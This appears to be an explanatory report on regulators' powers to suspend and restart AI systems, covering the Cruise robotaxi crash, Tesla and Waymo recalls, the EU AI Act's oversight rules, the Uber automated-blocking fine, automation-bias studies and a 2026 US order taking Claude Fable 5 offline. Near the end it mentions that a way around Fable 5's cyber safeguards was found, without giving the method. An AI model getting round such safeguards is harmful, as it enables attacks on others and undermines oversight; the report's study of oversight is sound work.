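Many harms from AI would need this slower kind of control. A single refusal can't prove that a lending model unfairly rejects applicants from one group. A regulator could require the lender to suspend the model when the gap in approval rates between groups passes a threshold, but the regulator would have to choose the threshold and wait for enough applications to measure the gap reliably. Bad medical advice from a chatbot is even harder to count, because a patient who follows it may never find out that it was wrong.

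## Automated driving: the suspension of Cruise

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another car had just knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then drove on with her trapped underneath. Three weeks later the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers, citing the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to mention the dragging. Cruise's cars used machine learning to predict where people would walk, so they were more like today's AI systems than the 737 MAX or Knight's trading software were.

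### How a safety manoeuvre dragged a pedestrian

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced the collision together from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent:

1. The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction.
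2. A pedestrian entered the crosswalk against the signal and crossed in front of the Cruise car. The software predicted that she would be out of the way in time, so the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in its lane.
3. Oncoming traffic blocked her, and she stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking and threw her towards the Cruise car. Its driver fled.
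4. She entered the Cruise car's lane about 21 feet ahead of it. Braking at that moment would have avoided her, but the software sent the command half a second later. The car hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her.
5. The car stopped within two seconds. Its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over. A twentieth of a second after stopping, it moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.
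6. One wheel spun against her legs. The software detected a problem with the car's movement and stopped it. Otherwise it might have gone on for 100 feet.

The woman survived with severe injuries. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the software misjudged where she was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the usual sense, so an inspector who checked only that each part worked as designed would have passed the car.

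The pull-over was a safety feature meant to get a damaged car out of traffic. Stranded robotaxis had blocked streets and emergency crews in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that criticism of these incidents may have encouraged a design that moved aside quickly. The designer of any automatic stop has to choose what the system does in its last few seconds. Pulling over can be the best choice after a minor collision with another car, but the worst if a person is trapped underneath.

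Remote staff could not have prevented the dragging. Contractors in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the software had already started pulling over without waiting for their approval. Nobody at Cruise appears to have called the emergency services; a bystander did. Koopman argues that a safety driver in the car could have stopped the dragging and might have braked before the first impact.

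### What Cruise told the regulators

According to the programmer Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, a Cruise engineer sent an internal message about the dragging at 3:45 a.m., and by morning more than 100 employees knew about it. Senior managers decided not to correct a press statement that blamed the Nissan and left out the dragging. They planned to play the full video to officials and let it "speak for itself". That afternoon safety and engineering staff asked about grounding the fleet, and the chief executive and chief operating officer refused.

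In three meetings that day, including those with the DMV and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had tried to play the whole video but that internet problems had interrupted it. The DMV maintains that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. It learned what happened next from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

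According to Cruise, the law firm found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators in those briefings. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors but no regulators. The written reports are harder to excuse because NHTSA's form required a description of events after the crash, and Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day and ten-day reports. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

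### A suspension with immediate effect

The California DMV suspended Cruise's commercial service on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) gave two grounds: Cruise's vehicles were not safe for public operation, and the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV argued that the omission had hindered its ability to judge whether the cars were safe.

A second order from the California DMV (2023) suspended driverless testing. The crash had involved a car in commercial service, but the agency reasoned that test cars might respond to a pedestrian in the same way. This argument is sound for software, because a fault in a shared program is likely to be in every car.

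Cruise had to stop running its driverless cars at once, and police could impound any that stayed in operation. The company could request a hearing, but a request did not pause either order. The California DMV set no end date and left Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver in place (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The bank's payment assistant could have similar separate permits, so that a regulator could suspend unsupervised payments while clerks kept approving the others.

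The DMV can act this quickly because a company needs its permit to run driverless cars on California's roads, and the DMV can withdraw that permit without a court order. NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale. To force a recall, it has to investigate, establish a defect and give the company a chance to respond, which can take years.

To restart, Cruise had to show that it had taken "appropriate action to correct the deficiencies". The DMV told the company how to apply but put no test or threshold in the orders. The regulator had to judge the company's honesty as well as its equipment, as with Unit 1 at Three Mile Island.

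Quinn Emanuel called the suspension the result of a "proverbial self-inflicted wound", and Koopman thinks Cruise's poor disclosure, more than the crash, was arguably the main reason operations had to stop. The DMV could have suspended the permits on safety grounds alone, but that August, after a collision with a fire engine injured a passenger, it had only asked Cruise to halve its fleet. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first day, the agency might have accepted another reduction while engineers changed the software. A regulator that depends on a company's data can't safely set a partial limit once it doubts those data.

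### A cheap recall and small fines

Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere. It then recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) to NHTSA. With the updated software, the car would have stayed still after hitting the pedestrian. Cruise filed the report exactly a month after the crash and had already installed the update on its supervised test cars by then.

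A recall by software update costs little because nobody has to bring in a car or replace a part. Cruise and GM owned every vehicle, so they also had no customers to notify. Such a recall repairs cars quickly, but the regulator may see the repair only afterwards. In an earlier recall, over software that could wrongly predict the movement of articulated vehicles, Cruise had updated every affected car by 25 March 2023, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*. NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2023) records that Cruise notified the regulator on 4 April.

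Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If that was right, the chance of at least one such collision in the little over 5 million miles its cars had driven without drivers was between 5% and 39%. The crash doesn't disprove the estimate, but Cruise based it on past driving data and simulations after failing to foresee the crash itself.

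The penalties were small:

| Authority | Penalty | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides | $112,500 | Collision reports |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Two years of regular reports and meetings |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 | Three-year agreement with a safety compliance programme |

Claims Journal (2024) reported that the state commission fined Cruise the legal maximum, $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information. Cruise had first offered $75,000. The three penalties total $2.1 million, about what Cruise lost every seven hours in 2023. For a company like this, losing a permit is a much stronger threat than a fine.

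The reporting duties were more useful. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, Cruise had to report its mileage, software updates and known traffic violations every 90 days. It also had to tell the agency which safety benchmarks it would need to meet before expanding, and which results would lead it to scale back its operations.

The arrangement ended early. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the investigation of how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, citing the recall and the end of the company's operations. The agency had reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, of which five were collisions and three caused injuries.

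### What the suspension cost

GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, before the company had regained its driverless permits in California. Cruise was losing heavily before the crash, so not all of GM's losses can be attributed to the suspension. The table uses the results GM (2025) reported for its 2023 and 2024 financial years. The adjusted losses exclude interest, tax and one-off charges.

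| Item | Amount | Due to the suspension? |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted loss, January–September 2023 | $1,903 million | No |
| Adjusted loss, October–December 2023 | $792 million | Perhaps $158 million, the excess over the earlier quarterly average |
| Charges for pausing operations, 2023 | $478 million | Partly |
| Restructuring charges, January–September 2024 | $583 million | Partly, but they include the shelving of a new vehicle, the Origin |
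| Restructuring charges, October–December 2024 | $520 million | Indirectly at most; nearly all from ending the robotaxi business |

On these figures, the suspension cost up to about $636 million by the end of 2023, a fifth of Cruise's total loss for the year. That is probably too high, because Cruise also chose to pause its supervised and manual driving across the country, which the DMV had not required. Lost fares hardly mattered, because Cruise's revenue in the last quarter was $25 million, the same as a year earlier. The estimate excludes the $8 million that Cruise paid the pedestrian, according to SFist (2024), because Cruise would have owed compensation for the injury even without a suspension.

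GM might have left the business even without the suspension. GM (2024) blamed the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Cruise had accumulated over $10 billion in operating losses since 2016 on less than $500 million of revenue, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. But GM had been aiming for $1 billion of annual revenue by 2025 and cut spending only after the crash. The suspension probably brought the exit forward by giving competitors a year's lead, though a business closer to making a profit would have had more reason to wait for its permits.

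### Tesla's Autopilot: a recall that left the system on

In December 2023, while Cruise's cars were parked, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in the United States over Autopilot but left the system running in all of them. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but a human driver must supervise it and remains responsible, so it needed no driverless permit that California could suspend. The recall came 28 months after NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021, whereas the DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash.

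The agency was concerned that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to send out an update. The update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver turned on the steering feature or used it away from motorways, and could lock out drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The recall was in effect a controllability requirement that applied to the driver's supervision rather than to how the software drove.

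NHTSA closed the original investigation in April 2024, having identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. It described a critical gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do. It immediately opened a second investigation into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars had continued to crash and its own tests had raised doubts. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

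Two million cars will have some crashes whatever the software does, so crashes after an update don't prove that it failed. A proper test would compare crash rates per mile of Autopilot use before and after the update, and measure how long drivers looked away from the road. A regulator that leaves a system on should require the company to collect those figures from the first day. An optional safeguard makes the comparison harder, because the drivers who most need it may be the ones who turn it off.

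Federal regulators later turned to Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, which also requires supervision. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million vehicles after reports that the software had run red lights and broken other traffic laws. In December 2025 California's DMV threatened to suspend Tesla's sales licence for 30 days for misleading buyers with the name "Autopilot". Tesla avoided the suspension by dropping the term from its marketing in the state.

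### Supervising driverless fleets from a distance

Software recalls have since become routine for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. In May 2025 it recalled the software in 1,212 cars that could hit gates and chains, although it had installed the fix months earlier. That December it recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because they tended to drive past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported at least five violations in November, after Waymo told it that an update had addressed the problem. An update reaches the whole fleet within days but may not fix the fault, so a regulator needs evidence from the road before it treats the recall as complete.

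Remote staff are the other main safeguard. They usually advise the car's software instead of steering, and one person can help many cars because few need help at once. But when a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that staff fell behind. Some cars stopped in the road, and the company paused its service.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and each request for help takes a remote worker 30 seconds. If every car asks for help twice an hour, the requests keep about 17 people busy. If a power cut makes every car ask once every five minutes, the company needs 100 people. A regulator that accepts remote supervision as a restart condition should therefore test it against a citywide failure as well as under normal conditions. The same applies to a bank whose clerks review an AI assistant's unusual payments.

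California has made some of these duties explicit. Under a 2024 law whose main provisions took effect in July 2026, companies must provide a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and equip each car so that people at the scene can speak to a remote operator. Police who see a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice to the company. In 2025 the DMV also proposed standards for remote staff, along with powers to limit a fleet's size or where and when it runs, which would give the agency a formal option short of suspending the whole permit. The same year, Texas, which had required no state permit for driverless cars, passed a law creating an authorisation that officials can suspend or restrict.

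The California law also lets emergency officials send an electronic message marking out an area, for example around a fire. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. This is a shutdown order limited to a few streets, and the rest of the service keeps running. It raises the same choice between moving and staying put that Cruise's software got wrong, because a car told to leave may have someone underneath it. Any car that has just hit something should stay where it is until a person has checked, even if it is in the firefighters' way.

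## The European Union: the AI Act and the test of real human review

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers AI in many industries, unlike California's permits for driverless cars. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for screening job applicants and deciding who gets a loan. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee and stop them, and national authorities can order a dangerous one off the market.

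Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, nine days before they were due to take effect, the EU postponed them to December 2027 or later. An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already restricts important decisions that software makes without human involvement. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority used it to fine Uber €825 million.

### A credit-scoring model goes wrong

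Suppose a provider sells a credit-scoring model to banks, the deployers, for assessing loan applications. After an update, the model gives low scores to people from certain neighbourhoods, and one bank rejects thousands of them. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, but not the payment assistant in earlier examples, even if it sends large sums to the wrong people.

Once all the duties apply, the case should go like this:

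1. The bank sees the pattern in its refusals. If it has reason to think that the model endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authority.
2. The provider reports the incident to the authority in each country where it occurred, within 15 days of learning of it.
3. The provider investigates, and must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the model if it has reason to think that the model breaks the Act. It also tells its other customers.
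4. The authority takes "appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving the report.
5. If the authority evaluates the model and finds a breach, it gives the provider at most 15 working days to repair, withdraw or recall it.
6. If the provider does too little, the authority can restrict or ban the model in its own country, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

The reporting deadline is shorter for the worst incidents. Under *Article 73* in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, a provider has ten days to report a death and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which can mean the same unlawful practice in three EU countries at once. A model that rejects the same kinds of people in three countries could fall under the two-day limit. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

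Whether the provider has to report depends on the scale of the harm. The Commission published draft guidance for consultation in September 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). Under the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, a breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it interferes with those rights significantly and on a large scale. The draft's examples include a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. Wrongly refusing one applicant would not normally be reportable. This spares authorities many minor reports, but the provider must judge when scattered refusals add up to a pattern. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism that many terms in the definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined.

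Financial losses fit the definition poorly. It includes "serious harm to property", but the draft explains this mainly as damage that leaves property unusable. A bank whose AI system lost its customers' savings could argue that nothing reportable had happened.

The provider must inform the authorities before it alters the model in a way that could hide the cause. The draft counts software updates and changes to log files as such alterations. This need not delay a repair for long, because the provider only has to inform the authority first and can keep a copy of the faulty version. Under the draft, if the bank can't reach the provider within 24 hours, it takes over the provider's duties, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains.

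The European Commission's *Article 20* requires the provider to correct or disable the model even without an order. But applicants may have to wait if the provider delays. If the provider reports on the fifteenth day and the authority responds seven days later, the process would take 22 days, as long as California took to suspend Cruise. The formal procedure under the European Commission's *Article 79* can take longer because the authority has no deadline for its evaluation.

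When one country restricts an AI system, the others have three months to object. If neither they nor the Commission objects, the restriction counts as justified, and the other countries must take appropriate measures too. Article 82 of the AI Act also lets an authority act against a high-risk system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous. This power is valuable because the people who write the requirements can't foresee every way a system might fail.

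The Act has no separate test for putting a stopped system back into service. The provider must bring the system into line with the Act and, if the repair changes it substantially, repeat the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. For credit scoring, the provider carries out this check itself. After the 737 MAX crashes, by contrast, the US regulator took back responsibility for every finding it had delegated to Boeing's staff. An EU authority would do well to demand its own evidence before it lifts a restriction.

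### Duties that now wait until December 2027

EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) because, they said, technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. The table follows the regulation and the timetable in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the changes by the law firm A&O Shearman.

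| Duty or power | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2025, with new bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | August 2025 |
| Incident reports, and authorities' powers to restrict or recall | 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight, corrective action and deployers' duties, for listed uses such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
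| The same duties, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

In December 2026, an authority can already order the recall of a credit-scoring model under Article 79, but only if it finds a breach of the Act, and few of the Act's duties apply to such a model yet. The reporting duty has a similar gap because it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is among those postponed. A provider could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

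Existing models get a further exemption. If a provider lawfully sells the first copy of a credit-scoring model before 2 December 2027, it can go on selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements unless it significantly changes the design. On a literal reading, the exemption also covers incident reports and recall powers, so only the Act's bans still apply.

The exemption spares companies the expense of rebuilding systems that may work well. It also gives providers a reason to leave old designs alone or to describe each update as minor. A credit-scoring model could then go through a series of small changes without ever coming under the Act. European market regulators see the same problem with trading models.

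Borrowers have some protection in the meantime. Under the EU's revised consumer credit directive, which countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, applicants whose credit assessment involves automated processing can ask for an explanation and a human review of the decision. This right does not require the bank to stop using the model for other applicants.

### Powers over general-purpose models

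A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and a company may build a credit-scoring product on one. The Commission supervises the providers of these models itself, through its AI Office, and can demand documents and test a model. It can also require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers began in August 2026, along with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

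Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under the voluntary code of practice that many providers follow, the first report is due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* in November 2026 that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The legal scholar Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that one such incident, involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

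Under the 2026 regulation, the AI Office now supervises AI products whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. It also supervises AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. It could therefore restrict one company's faulty chatbot without withdrawing the underlying model from other businesses. If the credit-scoring company built its product on somebody else's model, the national authority would remain in charge.

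For the products it supervises, the AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and make a company keep its data. It can also make a company's commitments binding and reopen the case if the company breaks them. These commitments could serve as conditions for restarting a system, much like Cruise's agreement to report on its driving and set safety benchmarks.

The AI Office can also charge a company that disobeys an order up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, that is about €1.4 million a day, so the total would soon exceed the one-off fines that Cruise paid. But when a national authority asks the AI Office to step in, the office has up to four months to say whether it will, and it would have to respond much faster in an emergency.

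### What the stop button has to do

The rule on human oversight is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot when it behaves unexpectedly
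- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a computer recommends
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

The stop must let the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The safe state is less obvious for a credit-scoring model than for a machine with moving parts. If the bank's software treats a missing score as a refusal, stopping the model will reject every applicant. A better design would hold each application until a loan officer could read it, though the bank would then need enough loan officers and a plan for handling the queue.

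Providers only have to enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". The article doesn't set a maximum time for a stop to take effect or require regular tests, whereas EU trading firms must test their shutdown arrangements every year. The article is more exact about one use, remote biometric identification. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before a deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

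Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The draft European standard EN 18229-1 covers human oversight, logging and transparency. If the Commission accepts the final version and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act.

A checklist would be easy to write into such a standard but might not show whether human oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists with experiments on whether people catch a system's errors. An inspector can confirm in minutes that a button exists, but finding out whether a tired employee would press it at the right moment takes much longer, and the answer may differ from one bank to the next.

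### Uber and the missing reviewer

The Dutch case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. CNIL worked on the case with the Dutch authority, which led the investigation because Uber has its main European office in Amsterdam. The Dutch authority fined two Uber companies €824,990,000, according to CNIL's statement *Automated decisions* (2026).

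IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that the decision concerned accounts that Uber's software blocked between 2018 and 2022. The software blocked drivers temporarily when it flagged suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently when their customer ratings were too low. A blocked driver could not earn anything through Uber. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions to block drivers.

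Its legal basis was Article 22 of the GDPR, which prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Exceptions apply, for example, where the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented, but even then the person can insist on human intervention. The GDPR doesn't prohibit a company from scoring or deactivating drivers, as PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* points out. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about how it made the decisions.

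Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber would appeal the decision, which was dated 17 August 2026. The company called the fine disproportionate and said its policies included human reviews and ways for drivers to challenge a decision. It denies ever having automated permanent deactivations, according to Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026). Uber and the regulator therefore disagree partly about what happened, and the courts may reduce or cancel the fine.

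The case was a very slow way to stop harm. The fine came six years after the complaint, when Uber had already ended the practice and it was too late to help a driver who needed the account back in 2020. The same complaint also led to fines of €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024 for other breaches, bringing the total to about €1.12 billion. A total that large may persuade other companies to hire reviewers.

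The Dutch authority objected to temporary blocks as well as permanent ones, which limits how far companies can copy the automatic controls used in trading. A trader can resend a blocked order, but a driver who loses access for a week loses that week's income. A company could still let software block an account immediately if waiting would endanger passengers, but it would need a legal exception and a person ready to review the block quickly.

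### When a review is only nominal

Having an employee approve each decision without examining it would not have solved Uber's problem. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court heard an earlier case about drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found their involvement was little more than symbolic.

EU data protection authorities say in their guidelines that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant information. A company can't avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely apply whatever the software recommends.

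The EU's Court of Justice took this reasoning further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a loan. A bank can't avoid the rule by having a clerk sign each refusal if the clerk always follows the score.

For the bank in the example, the difference might look like this:

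| | Nominal review | Real review |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The clerk looks after the refusal has gone out | The clerk looks before the bank decides |
| Authority | Only a manager can depart from the score | The clerk can approve the loan |
| Information | The score | The application, the reasons for the score and the applicant's comments |
| Time | A few seconds | Long enough to read the file |
| Records | The bank counts completed reviews | The bank also checks whether clerks were right to agree or disagree |

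If a model is nearly always right, even a careful clerk will rarely reverse its decisions, so a low reversal rate does not prove that the review is a formality. An inspector needs to know what the clerk does when the model is wrong, and ordinary records rarely show this.

### What happens when people review AI

Experiments on human review have had discouraging results. The one closest to the credit-scoring example comes from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recruited 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made lending or hiring decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system that discriminated and others with recommendations from one programmed to be fair.

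Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, although participants' own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews, some said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

Wilson and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 people to choose between job candidates for 16 occupations, with advice from simulated AI systems that preferred certain racial groups. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, people chose candidates from each group at equal rates. With a biased system, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. The recommendations sometimes influenced even people who thought the advice was poor.

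Training does not reliably solve this. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those given sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the bad advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

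These tests were artificial, with no real money being lent and invented job candidates. The 44 doctors were also a small sample, and they had only 75 minutes for six cases. People might take more care when someone could lose a home or die. But they would also be reviewing hundreds of similar cases, long after the novelty had worn off, so real performance could easily be worse.

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to disagree with the AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors began using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, it weakens human oversight and the fallback, because both depend on people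 who can do the job without AI.

### Can the law ask for something people do badly?

Article 14 is open to Ben Green's objection that oversight rules rely on a check people can't perform. Having a reviewer can then make things worse, because a bank may release a poor model assuming its clerks will catch the mistakes, and can blame the clerks when they don't.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to help people remain aware of automation bias, but people can be aware of a bias and still have it. The duty also falls mainly on providers, who design the interface but don't set the reviewers' workload. They want technical standards to draw on research into how people work with AI, and they want deployers to be held responsible too.

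Defenders of oversight can reply that regulators already limit working hours in jobs where attention matters, such as flying planes and driving lorries. An authority could cap the number of files per clerk and require breaks. It could also regulate the interface. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues found that participants relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the recommendation. Participants liked these designs less, which is a reason to expect that companies won't adopt them voluntarily.

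The reply is persuasive only if somebody measures the results. At airports, X-ray machines insert fake images of weapons into pictures of real luggage, and supervisors record how many the screeners notice. A bank could test its reviewers in the same way, using invented loan applications with deliberately wrong model scores.

Suppose an authority required clerks to catch 80% of the planted errors. A clerk who catches 60% on average would have a 17% chance of passing a test with ten errors, but less than a 1% chance with fifty. The bank would have to keep real customers out of the test and prevent clerks from recognising the planted files, but neither is difficult.

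In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a fairer model reduced bias, but human oversight of the unfair model did not. An authority should therefore not let a discriminatory model restart merely because the bank has hired more reviewers. Even an excellent reviewer who reads one file at a time would miss a pattern that appears only in approval rates. Reviewers are more useful for catching individual errors, such as a missed salary payment or a debt that belongs to someone else.

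### What compliance was supposed to cost

When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it estimated that providers would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. It expected deployers to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time for human oversight.

A supporting study by Renda and colleagues gave a higher figure for a company that had none of the required measures in place:

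| Requirement | Estimated cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the system's price. The Act also requires a quality management system, which is a set of procedures a company uses to check its own work. A company without one would need to spend another €193,000 to €330,000 to create it and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

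Mueller (2021), of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used these figures to argue that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost a fifth. Some of the researchers behind the original study objected that this estimate applied the 17% to far too much of the market. Only a minority of AI systems are high-risk, and many companies already test and document their products. Their objection is sound for the economy as a whole, but a small company whose only product is high-risk would still bear the cost. In 2023 the trade association DigitalEurope warned that such a company, with up to 50 staff, could face costs of well over €300,000. DigitalEurope took its figures from the Commission's earlier work, so its estimate was not an independent check.

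The Commission's upper estimate of €8,000 a year for human oversight looks too low for a busy bank. At €32 an hour, it pays for 250 hours. If a proper review takes ten minutes, that is enough for 1,500 loan refusals a year, or about seven each working day. A bank that turns down 200 applications a day would need about €235,000 a year, about thirty times the estimate. That is still only a little over €5 per refused application, which is affordable compared with the value of most loans.

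Newer official figures are less specific. When the Commission proposed its digital reforms in November 2025, it expected them to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers changes to privacy, data and cybersecurity rules as well as the AI Act, so nobody can calculate a cost per AI system from it. The 2026 regulation does not update the old estimates. It cuts some costs by letting more small companies use a simplified quality management system, and adds a new one by letting the AI Office charge companies that break the rules for the full cost of investigating them.

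## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's, but its government has used export controls, the rules on what companies may send or sell abroad, to take two AI models out of service. On 12 June 2026, the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) described this as apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

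Officials issued the order because they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards and feared that people could use it for cyberattacks. Nobody had shown that anyone had been harmed.

### From launch to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the date of the partial easing, 26 June, comes from Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

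| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | Anthropic receives the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time and disables both models that night |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter containing the order |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce allows more than a hundred companies and some government agencies to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
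| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

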